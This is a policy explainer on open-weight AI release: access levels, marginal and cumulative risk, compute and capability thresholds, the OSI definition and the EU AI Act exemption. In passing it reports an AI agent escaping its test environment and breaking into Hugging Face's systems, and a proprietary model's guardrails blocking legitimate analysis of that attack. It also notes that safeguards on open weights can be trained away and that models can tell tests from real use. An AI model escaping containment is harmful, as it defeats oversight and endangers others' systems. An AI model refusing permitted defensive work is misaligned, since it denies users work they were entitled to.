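# Open-Weight AI Release Policy and How Governments and Developers Set Thresholds for Openness

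## What open-weight release means and why it is disputed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. These parameters, called weights, are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. Meta's Llama models, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and let others use the models through an app, a website or a programming interface.

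Governments, companies and researchers disagree over which models developers should release with open weights, and the question has become more urgent as open models have narrowed the gap with closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. By October it was a few months, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), although closed models still held the top eight places on the leaderboard the article cited. The three estimates rest on different tests, so they show the direction of the trend more reliably than its pace.

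### The parts of a model

Besides the weights, a developer who has trained a model has its architecture (the design that fixes how the model's numbers combine), the training code, the inference code that runs the finished model, the training data, and documentation such as the model card, which describes the model's purpose, performance and safety tests. The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues proposed in 2024, lists 17 components in all. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), it sorts releases into three classes (Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science) by how many components the developer publishes under open licences.

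The weights matter most to anyone who wants to use a model, because they hold the result of training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Someone who has the weights can avoid that cost and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data to adapt it to a task or change its behaviour. The weights cannot run by themselves, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires an open-weight model to include the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

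Even with all of that, an outsider cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what data went into it. Özcan and colleagues therefore object to calling such models "open source", which in software means published code under a licence that lets people change it and pass it on. Meta, for instance, publishes Llama with inference code but no training code, and under a restrictive licence. People disagree about how much a developer must disclose before a model counts as open source, and the Open Source AI Definition is the best-known attempt to settle the question.

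### From closed model to full release

Developers have several choices between secrecy and full publication. The table follows one by Bengio and colleagues, but the example in its last row, a model from the research institute Ai2, comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
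|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or interface | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests to the model from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to a task | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
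| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study the data and code, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

A developer can widen access to a model over time through a staged release. It may start with outside testers and then add API customers, and it publishes the weights last, if at all.

The licence that comes with the files is a legal permission that sets out who may use them, for what purposes, and on what terms they may pass on copies or altered versions. Standard software licences such as MIT and Apache mainly govern copying and redistribution and leave the purpose to the user. Some AI developers write their own licences that forbid particular uses. The OECD's *AI openness* describes a trade-off in which permissive terms encourage experiment but offer less protection against misuse, while restrictive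 terms may encourage investment in new models but may also limit collaboration.

However, a licence does not technically prevent anyone from running a model they have downloaded. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military projects used Llama models even though Meta's terms prohibited it. Such terms mainly deter companies that have assets and a reputation to lose, and do little to deter criminals or foreign armies.

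### What changes once the weights are public

The important dividing line in the table is between API access and open weights. Above that line, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a developer can update its safety filters, watch for abuse, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down. Once the weights are released, the developer can do none of these things to the copies that others hold. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which deters many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The provider of a closed model can also fix a flaw for all its users at once, whereas the publisher of an open one can only release a new version and hope that people switch.

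*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait, but waiting also deprives everyone who would have used the model in the meantime.

Those users can run the model on their own machines, even without an internet connection, so medical records or company secrets never leave the building. They can adapt it to a language or profession that the developer neglected. Nobody can withdraw their copy or change it overnight. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, a brief from the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, describes how an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse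 the attack with a proprietary model, but the model's safety guardrails blocked the work. The company then ran an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai on its own infrastructure and finished the analysis without sending sensitive data outside. Open-weight models can also save money. Revolut, a European online bank, says it cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

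Another argument for open weights is political. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to estimates in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Open weights let others use and alter models they could not afford to build. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in MIT Technology Review, considers protection against a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

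The main drawback of open-weight release is that safeguards are easier to remove. The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, screens what users ask and closes the accounts of those who abuse it. Once someone downloads a model's weights, only the training remains, and further training can undo it. This can happen by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals without the user noticing. One person can also remove a model's safeguards and repost it for others who lack the skill to do so.

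Two considerations limit the worry. The largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and alter, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to be responsible for most misuse of frontier models. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times better than models with defences added after training, though filtering may also weaken useful abilities.

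Much of the public dispute overlooks this common ground. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "It's entirely out of your hands". He added that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks, and he has since denied that Anthropic ever sought a ban on open models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accused him in November 2026 of exaggerating the dangers so that lawmakers would outlaw open models and leave him in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports both positions. LeCun's accusation concerns Amodei's motives and does not address his point about control, which is correct.

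Guillaume Princen of Anthropic said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", and Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that people can fix vulnerabilities they can see. Gilbert is right about a company securing its own systems, but someone who downloads a model to attack others has no wish to fix anything. The remaining disagreement is over how much harm a particular release adds to what people could already do.

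### Marginal risk and cumulative risk

Researchers call that quantity marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues define it as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The reasoning is counterfactual. If a search engine already returns the same dangerous instructions, withholding the model prevents no harm and costs its benefits. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built this idea into an assessment method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Applied to phishing, the use of deceptive emails to obtain passwords, they would run as follows:

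1. Specify the threat: who sends the emails, to whom, and what the model does for them.
2. Establish how much phishing goes on without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences, such as spam filters, cope.
4. Produce evidence of what the released weights add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier research on cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse against these steps and found it insufficient to show how much risk open models added. The American Action Forum calls the evidence of incremental risk limited and in some cases speculative, and wants policymakers to weigh it against demonstrated benefits, while Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. The finding by Kapoor and colleagues dates from 2024 and concerns much weaker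 models, so it is of little use in judging a release today. Their method remains more useful, though Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

How much risk an open release appears to add can depend on the baseline. The OECD suggests that the added risk may be fairly small where closed commercial systems already offer the same capabilities widely. But comparing capabilities alone understates the difference, for a would-be attacker, between a closed model that screens requests and a downloaded copy whose refusals have been trained away.

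Bengio and colleagues raise a separate objection: small increases can compound across successive releases into a substantial one, even if each looks acceptable by itself. Write $R_0$ for the risk before any release and $R_n$ for the risk after the $n$-th. The marginal risk of that release is

$$m_n = R_n - R_{n-1}.$$

A rule that admits every release with $m_n \le \varepsilon$ allows risk to rise by up to $N\varepsilon$ over $N$ releases. Suppose, for illustration, that an amateur group has a 1% chance of carrying out some attack and that each new model adds half a percentage point. After twelve releases the chance is 7%, even though every release complied with a half-point limit. Risk can accumulate this way because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The OECD calls this the "boiling frog" effect. For the same reason, OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of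 Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends that developers also consider absolute risk.

Marginal reasoning is still sound for the twelfth developer in this example, because holding its model back would lower the chance only to 6.5%, not to 1%. A government that cares about the total risk needs a different rule, such as a ceiling on $R_n$ or a baseline fixed at some date. Either rule is awkward because the last developer to arrive bears the burden of risk that earlier releases created.

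### Openness criteria, compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Policies on open models make three kinds of distinction, and treating them as one causes much confusion. The developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, publishes the weights and inference code, discloses nothing about the training data, and forbids military use in the licence.

**Openness criteria** are conditions on a model's licence and on what its developer discloses. Heron passes a test that requires only downloadable weights, but fails one that requires information about training data or freedom to use the model for any purpose. Governments can attach privileges to passing such a test, such as an exemption from paperwork or preference in public funding. The result doesn't show how dangerous Heron is. Publishing its training data, for example, would make it more open without changing its capabilities.

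**Compute thresholds** go by the amount of calculation that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers with a fractional part. Suppose Heron's developer ran 4,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip managed $10^{15}$ operations a second. Sixty days are about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is

$$4{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 5.2 \times 10^{6} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

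That would put Heron above the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Such a rule is attractive because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and days. But computing power only approximates ability. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training run, or from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes compute an even less reliable measure. A second invented model, Wren, might learn most of Heron's programming skill from Heron's answers with a tenth of the compute, and stay far below the threshold.

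**Capability thresholds** depend on what a model can do. They usually take an if-then form, in which a developer takes specified precautions if a model reaches a set level of ability in a given field. For example, Heron's developer might decide to keep the weights private if the model, working alone, breaks into a simulated company network in half of its attempts. This kind of threshold is the closest to what people fear, and it would apply to Wren.

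It is also the hardest line to apply. Heron might refuse the task as its developer ships it but succeed once someone has trained the refusals away, so Tse and colleagues hold that a developer must test altered versions before an open release. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A test showing that Heron can carry out the break-in is therefore a good reason to hold it back, but if the test finds no such ability, its developer must still decide how much doubt to accept about a release that nobody can undo.

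## How the Open Source AI Definition decides what counts as open

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software and approves the licences that meet it. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, which a release either passes or fails. Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, defended this design at two conferences in 2025, according to OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). He said OSI treats open source as a gate, though some people describe openness as a spectrum. Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems, have quite different licences, and both qualify as open source.

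### What a release must include

The Open Source Initiative starts from four freedoms, which it took from an older definition of free software. Anyone must be able to:

- use the system for any purpose, without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its parts
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- share it, changed or unchanged, for any purpose

The definition requires that people be free to use a system "for any purpose", which rules out many licences that AI developers write themselves. A licence does not qualify if it bans military use or makes large companies ask for permission. A developer may, however, require people who alter the model to publish their version under the same terms. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative treats safety as a separate issue, so even a licence that forbids weapons research does not qualify.

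These freedoms are of little use without the materials needed to exercise them. For software, OSI has long required the "preferred form" for making changes, which is the source code, because hardly anyone edits a compiled program. A trained model has no obvious equivalent, so OSI's definition requires the weights, code and information about the training data.

The developer must publish the model's weights and other settings under terms that OSI approves. It must also publish all the code used to train and run the model and to process and filter the data. The "data information" must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It must describe all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how the developer chose, labelled and cleaned it. It must also list the data that is publicly available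 and the data that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee.

The same requirements apply to a release of weights alone. A company that publishes weights under the permissive MIT licence, and nothing about how it made them, has released open weights but not "Open Source weights" in OSI's sense. The title of a September 2026 OSI post gives its view of such releases: *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*. According to IT-Online's *What is Open Weights?* (2026), OSI considers weights alone acceptable for low-stakes uses but insufficient in healthcare, self-driving vehicles or lending.

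### The dispute over training data

The most contentious choice in the definition was to accept a description of the training data in place of the data itself. According to the Open Source Initiative's published account, four working groups examined Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV in February 2024, and their members voted on which components people needed in order to use, study, modify and share each system. The result was "required" for training code, inference code, architecture and weights, and "maybe required" for training datasets.

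OSI then set the passing threshold just above "maybe", a choice it described as arbitrary. It wanted to see whether this would exclude Llama, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Phi but include Pythia, a research model from the non-profit EleutherAI whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States. OSI's board had demanded real examples of passing systems and a finished text by October 2024. Organisations that OSI consulted had warned that a slower process would leave European regulators to write their own definition.

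So OSI drew the line partly to match an existing sense of which models deserved to be called open source. The line may still be a good one, but the vote is weak support for it, and the case for it depends mostly on OSI's reasons.

OSI's conceptual reason is that training data does not play the same role for a model that source code plays for a program. A programmer changes software by editing the source and rebuilding. Someone who wants to change a trained model usually starts from the weights and trains further on new data, without going back to the original dataset. OSI concedes that the original data matters for studying a model, and claims only that practitioners do not necessarily use it to modify one.

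The legal reason is stronger. Patients may agree to let a developer train on their records without agreeing to publication. Some Indigenous knowledge has protections that do not fit open licences. Copyright differs between countries, and OSI's 2025 report cites Italy's claim to rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*. European law also allows developers to train on some copyrighted works but not to redistribute them. An article on All Things Open, the website of an open-source conference, argues that a duty to publish datasets could therefore lead developers to break the law, and would limit open-source AI to smaller datasets.

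The critics want all the data published, because people need it to understand and improve a model. Some proposed that developers release synthetic data where they cannot share the original. Others wanted versioned datasets, or a requirement that outsiders be able to reproduce the model from the original data, scripts and logs. OSI's account lists these objections without saying who made them. It also records complaints that the process was undemocratic and the choice of volunteers biased. Supporters had doubts as well. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed the text but called some questions about data sharing contentious, and OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* said parts of it needed further work.

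OSI replied that requiring developers to publish all training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since only models trained entirely on open data could qualify. It also said that its definition of open-source software never required programs to be reproducible, and that other bodies may set stricter standards. A user who distrusts the private part of a dataset can remove it and retrain on the public part.

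Very few people can use this last remedy because training a leading model costs so much. For everyone else, the data information is mainly useful for study. OSI says that people who build on a model can use the information to check for bias, copyright problems and data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data to plant a flaw. But a description contains only what the developer noticed and chose to write down, a weakness that OSI's reply does not address. If the developer's filters missed a poisoned document, the description will not mention it, whereas an outsider with the dataset could look for it.

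The claim that AI trained only on open data would be a tiny niche is also less convincing now. OSI itself reported in 2025 that more open datasets were appearing, including EleutherAI's Common Pile, and that Ai2 trains its OLMo models entirely on open data. Legal limits on sharing data are still a real obstacle for medical models, but they are a weaker excuse for withholding a general-purpose chatbot's training data than they were in 2024.

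OSI's FAQ says that developers must share any training data that the law allows others to copy and redistribute, but the definition itself requires only a list of public data and where to find it. A developer could therefore meet the definition as written by publishing the list and leaving others to collect the data, some of which will have disappeared from the web by then. OSI acknowledges that risk and says that communities will have to work out how to preserve such data.

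Meta objected from the opposite side. OODA Loop's *Open source AI must reveal its training data per new OSI definition* reports that Meta spokesperson Faith Eischen said there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older ones did not capture the complexity of current models. Meta had an interest in the matter, since it promoted Llama as open source and Llama does not meet OSI's definition. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, had no such stake. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* reports that he complained of a "one size fits all" approach and would have preferred OSI to define a spectrum of openness.

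### Grading a release by its components

The Model Openness Framework, a project of the Linux Foundation, comes closer to what Zaitsev wanted. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two ideas that the word "open" usually runs together. Openness, in their usage, concerns the licence on each component. Completeness concerns how many components the developer has published. The framework's three classes grade completeness, and each adds to the one below it:

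- Class III, Open Model, has the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card, which summarises the training data.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data.
- Class I, Open Science, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

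Openness remains a yes-or-no matter, because a model gets no class if any required component of Class III carries a restrictive licence. White and colleagues therefore classify GPT-J as open, since EleutherAI released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They call BLOOM "source-available" because its licence restricts use, although it is much better documented than GPT-J. They make an exception for the raw training datasets, which Class I, the top class, requires but accepts under any licence or none.

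OSI borrowed from this framework. Its draft of April 2024 took 11 of the 17 components and attached licence conditions to them, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. The Open Source Initiative also published a checklist that sorts the components into required and optional, and it describes the definition as a bar laid across the framework's classes. The bar does not fall neatly between two of them:

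| Component | Lowest class that requires it | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and final weights | III | Required |
| Model card and evaluation results | III | Optional |
| Training and inference code | II | Required |
| Evaluation code and data | II | Optional |
| Code that prepared the data | I | Required |
| Training datasets | I | Detailed information can replace them |

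A Class II release can therefore fail OSI's test because the developer kept the data-preparation code private. A release that passes OSI's test can also fall short of even Class III if it comes without a model card or evaluation results. OSI wants people to be able to rework the model, while documentation that helps them judge it also counts under the framework.

The OECD's *AI openness*, a primer for policymakers, describes degrees of openness and concentrates on open weights, because the term "open source" comes from software and does not fully capture what developers release with a model. This suits an official who is weighing benefits against risks, since the weights determine most of both, but it offers no test for an official who must decide whether a particular company qualifies for a subsidy. The G7 digital ministers took a similar position in June 2026, when they called for shared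 language on AI openness and rejected a simple division into open and closed, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026).

A spectrum describes releases better than a yes-or-no test does. But Jordan Maris, OSI's policy analyst for the EU, argues that lawmakers need a clear boundary because they write special provisions for open source. He is right that an exemption either applies or does not. A legislature that adopted the framework's classes would still have to choose which class qualifies for the exemption, and deciding whether to require Class I would reopen the argument over training data.

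### OLMo, Mixtral and Llama 2

In the spring of 2024, OSI asked volunteers to test drafts of the definition on 13 systems whose developers called them open. OLMo passed, as did Pythia, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project. Ai2 publishes OLMo's weights, training code and data under terms that allow any use, so OLMo's result doesn't depend on whether a description can replace the data. Under the Linux Foundation's framework, OLMo is a likely candidate for Class I, provided each version comes with its checkpoints and documentation.

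Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, failed to meet the definition because Mistral kept the training code private and said very little about the data. The licence was not a problem, since Mistral released the weights under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Strictly, Mixtral would also miss Class III in the framework because it has no data card. These omissions may not matter at all to a company that wants to run a model on its own computers, but they matter to a researcher who wants to know whether Mixtral scored well on a test because the answers were in its training data.

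Llama 2 failed on both the licence and the components. Meta withheld the training data, and its terms require special permission from any company whose products have more than 700 million users. TechTarget reports that the Llama licence also bans using the models to train competitors and restricts where and how they can be used. Llama 2 does not qualify for any class in the framework, regardless of how much documentation Meta supplies.

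The BigScience research collaboration built BLOOM in the open, but the model's licence forbids a list of harmful uses. The volunteers judged that BLOOM would probably pass if its developers changed those terms. OSI's test thus puts a well-documented model in the same category as models that disclose far less, and a government that cared mainly about transparency would have reason to treat BLOOM more favourably.

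These results are less conclusive than a list of passes and failures suggests. Most volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the documents they needed, and LLM360 judged its own models compliant. The volunteers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8 of the definition, and OSI says the results are not certifications. They apply only to the 2024 versions of the models. OSI has since praised IBM's Granite models and DeepSeek R1 for releasing progressively more of their training code, without saying that either meets the definition.

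### "Open" as a selling point

Critics accuse a company of open-washing when it markets a model as open while withholding what the word implies. White and colleagues attribute part of the problem to confusion. Developers apply software licences to weights, which are data. Some fine-tune a model that has a restrictive licence and publish the result under Apache 2.0, which they have no right to do. At the time of their paper, 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face had no licence, so users could not tell what the owners permitted.

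Maris points out that the "open source" label can also bring companies regulatory relief, which lawmakers grant on the assumption that open-source AI spreads research and growth. A licence that shuts out large competitors weakens that assumption. OSI complained in its 2025 report that many people still say "open source AI" when they mean weights alone. According to TechTarget, the G7 ministers apply the term "open washing" to publishers who advertise an Apache licence while keeping the weights, data or training code private.

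The two complaints concern different harms. A firm that wrongly believes Llama is open source may build a product that breaches Meta's terms, and Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, warns that unclear drafting in such licences adds legal risk. A firm that makes the same mistake about Mixtral does not face that danger, but it gets less transparency than it expected.

### Who maintains the criteria and who uses them

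OSI's board approved the definition and would have to approve any new version. An AI Committee was to follow developers' experience and suggest changes every quarter. *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a session at the 2025 All Things Open conference, was to include news of recommendations to the board for an updated text. In October 2026 OSI held a working session on how to apply the definition, the first in a series it announced as *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). No new version had appeared by 1 December 2026, and OSI's website still listed version 1.0 on the day it posted *ATO 2026* (2026), a report on that year's conference.

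Nobody officially checks models against the definition. OSI reviews licences and other legal terms but not individual systems. It has always taken this approach with software, and the volunteers' trouble finding documents reinforced it. OSI's checklist includes a warning that it is not an operating manual for evaluation. A developer's claim to meet the definition therefore goes unverified until someone else examines the files.

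LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI arm, released a test version of the Model Openness Tool in 2024. A user enters which components a developer has published and under which licences, and the tool returns an openness score and a class. The score's reliability depends on the accuracy of what the user enters. The Generative AI Commons, a group within LF AI & Data that anyone may join, maintains the framework and produced its stable version 1.0, *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), that December.

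Most changes since then have been in licences. OSI requires approved "terms" for weights and avoids the word "licence" because courts have not decided whether copyright covers weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation thinks it does not, in which case a copyright licence would have little to cover. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for models, and Nvidia said it would use the licence for future releases in four model families. Dolan submitted OpenMDW-1.1 to OSI for approval in August, according to Open Source For You. Approval would settle whether the terms are open enough, but a model released as weights alone under OpenMDW would still not meet the definition, which also requires code and information about the training data.

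Some public bodies and officials have endorsed the definition. France's digital directorate, DINUM, was among the first endorsers, and the Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations* includes Audrey Tang of Taiwan's government and an official from the Dominican Republic's ministry of public administration. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which sets a standard for open technology that serves development goals, told the Open Source Initiative that it would build on the definition when it updated its treatment of AI. These endorsements are not binding, and OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the definition "did not gain support" and prefers methods that measure components. That conclusion is too harsh, since the definition's backers include Mozilla, SUSE and Bloomberg. However, the developers among the first endorsers were mostly research groups and small firms,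 and none of them makes the most widely used open-weight models.

Lawmakers have not followed the Open Source AI Definition. The United States has no enacted law on open models, and China promotes them without defining them, according to *We Shouldn’t Have One Definition To AI Open Source Models*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Eurasia Review. The piece argues for letting several definitions compete while the industry matures, though it accepts that regulators will eventually need a common one. A bill in the US Congress uses its own term, "qualified open model". OSI had hurried to get ahead of regulators in the European Union, where a developer who wants the AI Act's open-source exemption must meet a licence test written into the Act.

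## How the EU AI Act exempts open-source models and where the exemption ends

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has its own test of openness and does not use the Open Source AI Definition. Developers whose models pass the test have less paperwork to do, unless training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The rules apply to anyone who supplies a model in the EU in the course of business, including an American or Chinese company that gives its weights away.

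The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI cover models that can perform a wide range of tasks competently and that other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute its training used. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these rules, and it says it will follow its own interpretation.

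### Which duties an open-source developer escapes

The Act calls whoever develops a model and puts it on the market under their own name its "provider". If a company uploads a model to Hugging Face, the company is the provider and Hugging Face is not. The exemption is in Article 53, which the European Commission's online edition of the Act gives as it stood in July 2026, and in Article 54. The provider of an open-source model does not have to:

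- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, ready for the authorities on request
- supply information about the model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their products
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

An exempt provider still has two duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights that owners have reserved. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.

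In the Act's preamble, lawmakers justified the exemption by saying that open-source models can contribute to research and growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights along with information about the architecture and usage is already very transparent. The European Commission adds that such a release may reveal nothing about the training data or copyright compliance, which is why the duties covering both still apply.

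Transparency is a weaker reason for exempting open models from the technical documentation requirement. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, the documentation covers the training process, the data used for testing and the energy consumed, and nobody can learn these from the weights. A regulator may therefore know less at first about an exempt open model than about a closed one of the same size.

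### What the licence must allow

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines sort common licence conditions as follows.

| Condition | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Credit the original developer | Yes |
| Pass on copies and altered versions under the same or comparable terms | Yes |
| Verify users for safety, without unfair discrimination (by country of origin, for example) | Yes |
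| No use in areas where it would pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if proportionate and based on objective criteria |
| Non-commercial or research use only | No |
| Extra licence above a set number of monthly users | No |
| Separate commercial licence for particular uses | No |
| No redistribution | No |

A user cap like Llama 2's disqualifies a licence, while Apache 2.0 and MIT pass easily.

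The condition on risky uses is the hardest to apply. The European Commission says in one paragraph that a licence should allow use without any restrictions beyond attribution and sharing on the same terms, but a few paragraphs later it also allows "specific, safety-oriented terms". A developer who wants to forbid military use cannot be sure which passage would apply, so the safest course is to leave that restriction out.

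The EU's test is also more lenient than OSI's on this point. BLOOM might satisfy the Commission if each of its use restrictions addresses a serious risk.

### Payment and publication

The exemption also requires that the developer not monetize access to the model. A developer does not qualify if it gives academics free access but charges companies, or if it makes users buy support to get the model. Hosting the model only on the developer's own site, behind a fee or alongside paid advertisements, also counts as monetization. So does requiring users' personal data, unless the developer processes the data strictly for security.

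A company can sell support, plug-ins or a premium version of the model without losing the exemption, provided that the free version works without them. This allows the common business model of giving away one version and selling a better one.

Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. The usage information must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it into a product. The developer can keep the training and data-preparation code private, so the exemption is available to many open-weight models, such as Mixtral, that OSI would not call open source.

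### Above $10^{25}$ FLOP

The open-source exemption does not cover a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", whatever its licence. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or the harm they could do to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the $10^{26}$ threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

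The developer then has all the ordinary duties, including those that open-source providers are otherwise exempt from, and several more. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

Some of these duties are hard to apply to open weights. The Commission expects providers to keep assessing and reducing risk for as long as a model is in use. Once the weights are public, the provider can still assess the risk but can do little to reduce it, and protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose. Providers of open models therefore have to do most of this work before release.

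The Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, such as later fine-tuning, when they calculate its total training compute. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discarded. Compute used for evaluations does not count, nor does compute used for failed experiments that taught the researchers something but did not contribute to the model's capabilities.

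The compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation does not count either. Take the two invented models from the first section. Heron took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and Wren learned from Heron's answers with a tenth of that. Suppose that Heron used another $10^{24}$ FLOP to write those answers, and that nobody published them. Wren's total is

$$2 \times 10^{24} + 1 \times 10^{24} = 3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

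which is well below the threshold. With Heron's own training included, it would be $2.3 \times 10^{25}$, well above it. The exclusion is practical, since Wren's developer may have no idea how much compute Heron took, but it leaves out the very thing that made Wren capable.

Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports $9 \times 10^{24}$ floating-point operations in good faith could therefore have used as many as $1.17 \times 10^{25}$.

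### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers book their computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Heron's developer would report about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and explain how it arrived at the figure.

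The developer can argue in the same notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. It might submit benchmark scores to show that Heron trails the most advanced models. Those models keep improving, so the argument gets stronger each year for a model of Heron's size. But the developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the developer is told of the decision.

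Safeguards do not help a developer's rebuttal, because the European Commission considers a model with such capabilities to pose systemic risk even if its developer has taken steps to reduce that risk. This rule is sensible for open-weight models in particular, since their safeguards are easy to remove.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include capability tests, the number of users and access to tools, according to an older European Commission Q&A. Under Article 52, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The article also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

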